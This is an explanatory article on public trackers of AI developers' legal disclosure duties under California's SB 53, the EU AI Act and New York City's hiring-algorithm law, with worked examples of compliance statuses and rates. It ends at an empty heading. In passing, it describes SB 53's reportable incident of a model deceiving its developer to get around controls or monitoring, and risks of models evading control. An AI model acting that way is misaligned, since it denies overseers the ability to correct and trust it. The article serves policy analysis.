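# Tracking compliance with AI laws: public dashboards and progress indicators for AI developers' legal duties

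## The disclosure duties and the kinds of tracker

A compliance tracker is a public record, updated over time, of which companies have met which legal duties. AI developers became a subject for such records in August 2025, when the European Union began requiring them to publish documents about their models. California followed in January 2026. Depending on the law, the documents describe how a company assesses severe risks, what it found when it tested a new model, or what data it used for training. Regulators, researchers and watchdog groups note what is there and what is missing. They start by asking whether a given company has published what the law requires for its newest model, and how an outsider would know.

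For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions on 17 November 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. A system card is a developer's report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards, and California accepts one in place of a separate report if it contains the required information. An outsider can check the timing online in a couple of minutes, and the card was published soon enough because it came out on the day of release. Checking whether it contains everything on California's list takes longer, since somebody has to read it against the statute. The EU also requires a summary of training data on an official template, and the card's chapter on data and training cannot replace that summary. Reading these documents cannot establish whether OpenAI ran its tests in the way the card describes.

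### The duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines two classes of developer, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

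Large frontier developers must produce a safety framework (in the statute, a "frontier AI framework") describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model's contribution must come from giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework has to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models used only inside the company.

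Developers must then publish a transparency report for each new model. A smaller frontier developer needs to give only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

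The EU's AI Act also covers much smaller developers. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's guidance, the duty also applies to models released under free and open-source licences. Providers must use the Commission's template, which covers general information about the model and its training content, a list of data sources, and details of data processing, such as the removal of illegal material.

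Companies can voluntarily sign the 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties. For the most advanced models, the Code covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A signatory describes its approach to managing those models' risks in a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code calls for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a framework's absence from a signatory's website does not by itself prove a breach.

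| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | Large frontier developer | Having a frontier model | In force since 1 January 2026 | The public, on the company's website | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: review of the framework | Large frontier developer | Passing of a year | At least once a year | Nobody, unless the text changes | None listed for the review alone |
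| SB 53: modified framework with a justification | Large frontier developer | Material modification | 30 days | The public, on the company's website | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public, on the company's website | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
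| SB 53: incident report | Every frontier developer | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| EU: training-data summary | Every provider of a general-purpose AI model | Placing the model on the EU market | By the day of placing; 2 August 2027 for models from before 2 August 2025 | The public, on the provider's website and alongside the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
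| EU Code of Practice: safety framework | Signatories with the most advanced models | Signing the Code (voluntary) | Underlying duties in force since 2 August 2025 | AI Office | None for staying out of the Code; the EU fine above for breaching the Act |

Some of the triggers depend on the company's own judgment. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides when a model has changed that much. An outsider who notices an update without a report therefore has to check the developer's rule before calling the report late. The statute does not define a "material modification" of the framework either. It can also be unclear which companies owe these documents, because that depends on training compute, which outsiders often have to estimate. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. Each year,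 starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

The penalty column also has gaps. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Missing a yearly review is not on the list of punishable failures, but it may be punishable indirectly if the company's framework promises one, because the company would then have failed to comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the size of the fine depends on severity. An earlier version of the bill had a ceiling of $10 million, according to the list of amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).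 In the EU, the ceiling is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with company size once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers need not report any other near miss to the state. Incident reports are confidential, as are the summaries that large developers send to the same office, normally every three months, on the risks from using their models internally. The people who run a public tracker therefore can't check either.

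The deadline for the EU summary depends on when a model came out. Providers have had to publish one for each new model since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so during the year in between a missing summary was a breach that the Office could not fine. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, so a tracker would be wrong to mark the provider of a 2024 model as non-compliant in December 2026. These providers may also leave gaps where information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they declare and justify the gaps.

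California may soon add to these duties. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The duties in the table stand unless the legislature changes them.

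### From the Seoul commitments to New York and Illinois

Companies were publishing safety frameworks before any of these laws required them to. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge with no fines for breaking it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their models would do so before the next summit, in France. More organisations joined later; the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories and gives February 2025 as the deadline for the frameworks.

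SB 53 made this practice a legal duty. In the statute's findings, California's legislators credit the major developers with voluntarily making frameworks an industry practice. They say they are making the reporting mandatory because not all of these developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that, like California's, are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), both new laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the independent audits in the Illinois law start on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, puts the start of the Illinois framework duty in 2028. If so, the Illinois law's first year would mainly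 involve a disclosure statement to the state and whistleblower protections.

### Law trackers, self-assessment checkers and compliance trackers

A search for "AI Act tracker" or "compliance checker" turns up plenty of tools, but most can't be used to answer the question about GPT-6.2. Law trackers record which laws exist and how far bills have progressed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), for instance, lists the bill as passed, with "100% progression". This figure measures the bill's passage through the legislature and would be the same if no company had ever published a framework. AGORA, an archive, gives more detail, with the full text, a summary and thematic tags for each document. It also has an entry for the Seoul pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is labelled as not enacted. The builder of a compliance tracker would start with an archive like this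 because it supplies the wording of each duty, but it doesn't record who has complied.

Self-assessment checkers are for the firms that owe the duties. A user describes an AI system, usually by answering a questionnaire about its purpose, its field of use and the firm's role, and the tool returns a report on the duties that probably apply. The best-known checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, identifies 45 checkers and examines 12 of them closely. They ran six invented scenarios, including one about a provider of a general-purpose model, through the eight tools that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

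The reports were vague. In the average report, about 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "if". Tao and colleagues accept that some hedging is proper because the answer can depend on facts the tool lacks, but the reports often failed to distinguish missing facts from real qualifications in the law. Coverage of the duties discussed here was also patchy. Nine of the 12 tools addressed whether a general-purpose model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" class, seven addressed Article 53, which includes the training-data summary, and six addressed Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Tao and colleagues warn that firms may come away with "a false sense of compliance".

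A more basic obstacle for outsiders, which better software would not remove, is that questionnaire checkers rely on the firm's own answers and return the results to the firm. One of the 12 tools is a partial exception. It compares model documentation with a checklist drawn from the Act and identifies missing items, so a third party could in principle use it on a company's published documents.

A compliance tracker is designed to work from outside the companies it tracks. For each duty, its operators look for the document where the law says it should be and record what they find, for which model and on what date. They repeat this for each company and each new release. The hard part is deciding how to record the result, because "complied" can mean at least three things.

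### Publication, adequacy and adherence

The simplest of these is publication, meaning whether the required document was posted in the right place by the deadline. Anthropic has announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework, the safety framework it wrote for SB 53, is public. Anyone can follow the link to confirm this, and two people who check will nearly always agree.

Adequacy concerns whether the document contains what it should. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes a disputed example. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53. The framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and to give the model a tier from one to three in each.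 The system cards for its next three major releases, the last of them GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. Its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 report risk assessments, but under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the company describes as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control. The cards therefore meet the duty to publish, and the dispute is over their contents. The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the wording of SB 53, which requires summaries of the assessments that a company conducted under the framework it published for the law. But no court has ruled on the point,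 and OpenAI may argue that the two policies form a single system.

Whether a disclosure is adequate also depends on the standard used to judge it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A vague framework could therefore satisfy the statute even if a researcher with stricter criteria rated it poorly. Whoever runs a tracker has to state whether it measures disclosures against the statute or against stricter criteria.

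Adherence is whether the company does what its document promises. The law lets a large developer choose most of its own rules and then requires it to follow them. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini, "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". OpenAI promised to assess every new model in four categories and assign the tiers. If it never did this for GPT-6 Astra, it failed to adhere to its framework. If it did the work but left the results out of the card, the card would look the same, but the failure would be one of adequacy.

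Observers of SB 53 disagree about how an outsider could find out whether a developer has complied. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a law under which companies design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law contains no systematic means of verification and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the statute favours the critics, because it protects whistleblowers and provides for incident reports but includes no routine inspection. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California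 will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

In September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry into incidents involving its models, and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office can use a subpoena to obtain internal records that no watchdog will see, but this one responds to particular incidents at one company. A tracker that recorded the lawsuit as a finding of breach would be treating an allegation as proven.

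Illinois has chosen a more regular check on adherence. An independent third party will audit companies every year to confirm that they comply with their own frameworks. New York's legislators passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders will learn about adherence mostly from leaks, investigations and the companies' own documents.

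## Turning a legal duty into a progress indicator

Two people can disagree about whether a company has published a document if they haven't agreed on what to look for. A tracker therefore needs indicators, which are questions with fixed rules for answering them from evidence. "Did OpenAI publish a transparency report for GPT-6 Astra on its website by the day it deployed the model?" is much closer to an indicator than "Is OpenAI transparent?", which has no such rule. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a report and which day counts as deployment.

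### From a sentence of law to a row

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the main sentence on transparency reports requires a frontier developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The operator of a tracker lists each condition in that sentence separately and adds columns for the result of the check.

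| Column | What the operator enters | Entry for a transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The act that the law requires, with the section number | Publish a transparency report, section 22757.12(c) |
| Company | The legal entity that owes the duty | The frontier developer, marked as large or not |
| Trigger | The event that creates the duty | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
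| Due date | The last day for compliance | The day of deployment |
| Acceptable evidence | What would settle the question | A page or file on the developer's own website with the required items, alone or inside a system card |
| Status | The result | One of six labels, such as "met" or "not found" |
| Date checked | The day of the search | For example, 5 December 2026 |
| Archived copy | A saved version of the evidence | The file as it stood on the day of the search |

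The same model may need one company name in the California row and another in the EU row. For example, Anthropic develops its models in the United States, but Anthropic Ireland, Limited is the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

The trigger is deployment, which under SB 53 happens when a developer lets a third party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). An operator who took the ChatGPT launch as the trigger would probably set the due date too late, because the first organisations were third parties as well. The choice makes no difference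 in this case, because OpenAI announced the release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026), and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date.

The rule on acceptable evidence should settle predictable disputes in advance. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A redacted passage should therefore count as present only if the developer explains it. The operator also has to decide whether a link to another page is enough, since companies often keep their terms of use in a separate document.

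Operators need the date and the archived copy because companies edit these documents after release. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists edits on 9, 22 and 29 September. OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, removed a chart, corrected scores on a health benchmark and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anyone who opens the page in December sees a different document from the one due on 3 September, and nobody can use the page to prove that OpenAI published the information on Sol and Luna before 22 September. The log helps, but it is OpenAI's own account, and an outsider needs an earlier copy of the page to check it.

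### Worked example: the report for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026 and runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to the same model weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, so one dashboard row can probably cover both.

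Before looking for the report, the operator has to establish that Anthropic must produce one. The card's training section gives no compute figure, so the operator can't use it to confirm that the model passes California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But Anthropic says it complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and only large frontier developers have to write such a framework. Most operators would accept this as evidence that the duty applies. A large developer's report needs eleven items: seven required of every frontier developer and four summaries about risk.

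| Required item | What the card contains | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Address on the title page | Present |
| Way to contact the developer | Link to a support page | Present |
| Release date | 1 September 2026 on the title page, without a label | Present, if the document's date counts |
| Supported languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual; no list in the introduction | Unclear |
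| Output types | Text only | Present |
| Intended uses | "General use" for Fable, with no fuller statement in the introduction | Unclear |
| Restrictions on use | Link to the Usage Policy and an outline of the extra safeguards | Present, if links count |
| Risk assessments under the framework | Tests for chemical and biological risks, autonomy and alignment, among others | Present |
| Results of those assessments | For example, a rise in the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" | Present |
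| Involvement of outside evaluators | Most tests in-house; outside evaluators tested several versions of the model | Present |
| Other steps under the framework | Use of outside evaluators' input in the launch decision | Unclear without a comparison with the framework |

Eight items are present on most readings, and three depend on how strict the operator is. One of the three is the list of supported languages. Anthropic writes that Claude typically answers in the user's language and that quality varies by language. A later chapter reports scores on two multilingual benchmarks, but Anthropic doesn't necessarily support every language in them. A strict operator would want a list and enter "partly met", while a lenient one would accept the general statement and enter "met". The statute doesn't specify which is right, and either rule is defensible if the operator publishes it and applies it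 to every company.

A list of languages matters little, so it would be odd for a tracker to give a report without one the same mark as a report with no risk assessments. It makes sense to keep two indicators, one for whether a report appeared on time and another for whether it contains all eleven items. The card passes on timing if Anthropic's launch announcement confirms 1 September as the deployment date. Whether it passes on completeness depends on the rules for the three unclear items. Neither indicator measures the quality of the risk summaries, because assessing quality requires a grading scheme and a reader with some expertise.

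### The six statuses

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | The company owes the duty, but the deadline lies ahead | In December 2026, the EU training-data summary for a model from 2024 |
| Met | Acceptable evidence was in place by the due date | The Fable 5.1 card, on timing |
| Partly met | A document exists, but it came late or lacks a required item | The same card on completeness, under a strict rule for languages |
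| Not found | The company owes the duty, the deadline has passed, and a search turned up no acceptable document | A large developer with no safety framework on its website |
| Disputed | A named party has given reasons for alleging a breach, and the company denies it | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Coverage unknown | Public evidence doesn't establish whether the duty applies | A laboratory that keeps its training compute secret |

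An operator should apply these in a fixed order: coverage, the due date, the search, and then the contents of whatever the search finds. Coverage comes first because the deadline and the search don't matter until it is clear whether the law applies to a company or model. "Disputed" can replace any other result when somebody produces a reasoned objection. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI rejected the accusation. The operator should link to both statements and keep the "Disputed" label until a court, a regulator or a new document settles the matter.

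The label "not found" is the easiest to misread. It means that a search turned up nothing, and only a court can decide whether a developer violated the law. A missing report may have an innocent explanation. The dashboard's operator may have looked in the wrong place, outsiders may have had access to the model mainly for testing, or the company may have decided under its own rule that an update was too small to need a report. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and the public may never see that contract.

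A failed search is still some evidence of noncompliance under SB 53, which requires conspicuous publication on the developer's website. A report that a careful searcher can't find there may fall short of the law even if it exists. A failed search would be weaker evidence under a law that lets companies send the document privately to the people it concerns.

### Calculating a compliance rate

Readers of a tracker will want to know what share of companies comply. Suppose that M companies have met a duty, N have not met it, and U are unknown. Companies whose deadline lies ahead stay out of the calculation. The lowest possible rate assumes that every unknown company owes the duty and has failed to meet it. The highest assumes that they all owe it and have all met it:

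M / (M + N + U) ≤ compliance rate ≤ (M + U) / (M + N + U)

In an invented example, six of ten companies have met the duty, two have not, and the status of the other two is unknown. If the duty applies to all ten, the compliance rate is between 60% (6/10) and 80% (8/10). If it doesn't apply to the two unknown companies, they drop out of the denominator and the rate is 75% (6/8).

Mixed cases also fall inside the range. If one unknown company owes nothing and the other has complied, the rate is 7/9, or about 78%. If the other has failed, it is 6/9, or about 67%. This holds in general because leaving a company out never gives a lower rate than counting it as a failure, or a higher rate than counting it as a success. An operator can therefore publish "60% to 80%" without guessing which companies are covered. Publishing only "75%" would require an assumption about the two unknown companies that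 readers couldn't see.

The width of the range is U/(M+N+U), or 20 percentage points here. With only ten companies, each additional unknown widens the range by 10 points, so four unknowns would make it 40 points wide.

The operator still has to decide how to sort the rows. Disputed cases belong with the unknowns, since the public evidence doesn't settle them. For partly met cases, the operator can calculate the range twice. If one of the six successes in the invented example were a report with a missing item, a strict count would give 50% to 70% and a lenient one 60% to 80%. The range also doesn't allow for mistakes in the search. If one of the two missing reports turned out to have been posted on time on a neglected page, the range would move to 70% to 90%. N should therefore include only companies that clearly owe the duty and whose websites somebody has searched properly.

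### Why the list of covered companies and models is uncertain

Much of the uncertainty comes from training compute, which developers often keep secret. The training sections of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card include no figure for it. Outsiders can estimate it, but their estimates are least useful for models near the threshold. Suppose an analyst estimates that a model's training took 5 × 10^25 operations and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction (again, the figures are invented). The true number is then between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26.

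DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which gives its developer extra duties. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would trigger the EU's extra duties but fall outside SB 53. An operator who keeps one list of "frontier models" for both laws will get some rows wrong.

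A reporting duty can also cover some of a company's models and not others. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes together with that of the original training run. A lightly updated version of a model above the threshold is therefore also above it, but needs a new report only if the developer has modified it substantially. A small model trained from scratch may fall below the threshold and need no report. A missing report for a small model is weak evidence of noncompliance unless the dashboard's operator knows how the developer trained the model.

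Revenue determines whether a developer owes a framework and the four risk summaries. The $500 million test counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. A laboratory with $40 million in sales could count as large because of its parent's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the list of large developers can change every January, and private companies don't always publish their revenue.

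Some companies indicate that they consider themselves covered. xAI (2025) writes that its framework "complies with" SB 53. This is good evidence that xAI regards itself as a large frontier developer, but not that the framework contains what the law requires. It also doesn't prove that SB 53 covers xAI, because companies sometimes follow rules that don't bind them, out of caution or to protect their reputation. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one of the choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53 is which companies frontier laws should cover.

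The phrase "substantially modified" leaves the most room for judgment. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Google's Gemini Deep Think. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on it. Users therefore appear to have had a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. Google said it had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Deep Think was running on a new or substantially modified model, Google owed a report on the day of the update and published it a week late. If the change was minor under Google's own rule, no report was due. Without more information from Google, "coverage unknown" is the fairer entry.

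The operator also has to find out whether and when a model reached the EU market, because the duty to publish a training-data summary starts then. A US launch date is not enough. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. For Meta, the EU figure was about 26%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable.

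Delays in releasing models in the EU and the UK have become rarer. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model from either market, although several models went only to selected organisations. Past cases still show how easily an operator could pick the wrong date. An operator who relied on the launch of the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU would have dated the model's arrival there 71 days late, because EU developers could build on it through its programming interface from the same day as in the United States.

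### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The best evidence on how much such uncertainty matters comes from a different kind of AI law. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results publicly, and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports on researchers' attempt to count how many employers had complied.

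The researchers listed companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added some large internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits, and drew a random sample of 391 employers from that list. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students had an hour's training and were told to record anything that might be relevant. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and only 31% of the suspected audit reports were real. They also emailed the employers, and the 26 replies produced two more audit reports.

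Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers refused to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other considerations. Two employers could buy identical software and have different duties, depending on how their managers use the results, which outsiders can't see.

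The researchers call it "null compliance" when an investigator finds no document and can't tell whether the employer owed one. They give seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, only some of which are breaches. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit it prefers to keep private. It may have sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows. Or the document may be online where the students didn't find it. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply.

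Applying the formula from the invented example to the 267 employers with jobs in the city gives a compliance rate between 5% and 100%. M is 14, U is 253, and N is zero because the researchers couldn't confirm any breaches. Better searching could raise the lower figure a little, but lowering the upper one would require knowing which employers use which tools, and how.

It also isn't safe to assume that the unknown employers resemble the known ones. The published audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and US regulators and lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that line and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took its audit down before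 the students began their search, and a copy archived by others showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The researchers couldn't establish why the audit had been removed, and the employer didn't answer them. Even so, the case is a good reason to include the archive column and to distrust the 75% in the invented example, which an operator would get by assuming that unknown companies comply as often as the rest.

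SB 53 should leave fewer companies unsure whether they are covered than the New York law does. Its scope depends on compute and revenue, which are definite amounts even if the public can't see them, rather than on how managers weigh a score. Few companies can afford to train a model at this scale, and some of them have said that SB 53 covers them. The part of SB 53 most like the New York test is "substantially modified", where the developer writes the rule and then decides whether its own update meets it. A tracker of SB 53 is therefore likely to be more reliable on which companies must have a framework than on which updates needed a report.

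In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, which judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Some companies may have had more than one, so 17 out of 32 is not a failure rate. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. The difference in results shows that two official reviewers can reach very different counts from the same documents when one skips the agreed procedure.

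The choice of companies was a further weakness. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing employers with published audits, so the review left out employers that had published none. The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but complaints seldom reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Under such a system, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, so an operator should not enter "met" just because nobody has complained.

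The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the auditors had identified, though it may review some.

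## Counting which companies have published safety frameworks

Companies signed the Seoul pledge of May 2024 by name, 16 at the summit and four later, so trackers know which ones promised a safety framework. In New York, by contrast, researchers couldn't tell which employers owed an audit. The signatories promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks" (AGORA's copy of the text) by 10 February 2025 (The Midas Project, 2025). Trackers can tell that Mistral AI promised a framework without estimating its training compute, but they disagree about which documents count as one.

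### How three trackers recorded the Seoul promise

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of links to companies' policies, titled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list included 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It also named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published something that METR didn't accept as a framework. METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

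The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker covered the 16 original signatories and applied a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, the group announced that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise as described". The wording is ambiguous, but it must mean that each company missed at least one component, because METR was listing published frameworks from Meta and xAI by the following month. A company like Meta could publish a framework and still fail this test, so the announcement does not mean that most companies had published nothing.

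The third record is one of 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine leading companies, seven of which signed the Seoul pledge. Each signatory's entry records whether a framework exists and how far the company has put it into practice, but only the first part is useful for counting publications. Anthropic's entry, for example, reads "published & substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

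| | METR | The Midas Project | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | All 20 signatories | The 16 original signatories | Nine leading companies, seven of them signatories |
| Test | The company has published its own framework | The company has met every component of the promise | A framework exists, and the company is implementing it |
| Evidence | The document itself | The text of each policy, and evidence of implementation where there was any | Public documents up to 3 June 2026 and companies' survey answers |
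| Result | 12 had published | Most fell short on something | Five of the seven signatories had published |

The trackers contradict each other on one company, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). METR listed it as a non-publisher in March and December 2025. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company had published a framework and was implementing it. The institute's July 2026 entry reads "not published" and gives no reason for the change. The institute may have first relied on something the company told it, or accepted a document that it later rejected.

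The correction had a large effect on the institute's figures. All six signatories covered in the winter edition had published a framework, compared with five of seven (71%) in the summer edition. The drop comes entirely from the revised entry for Z.ai and the addition of Mistral AI, so it does not imply that any company withdrew its framework.

### What counts as a framework

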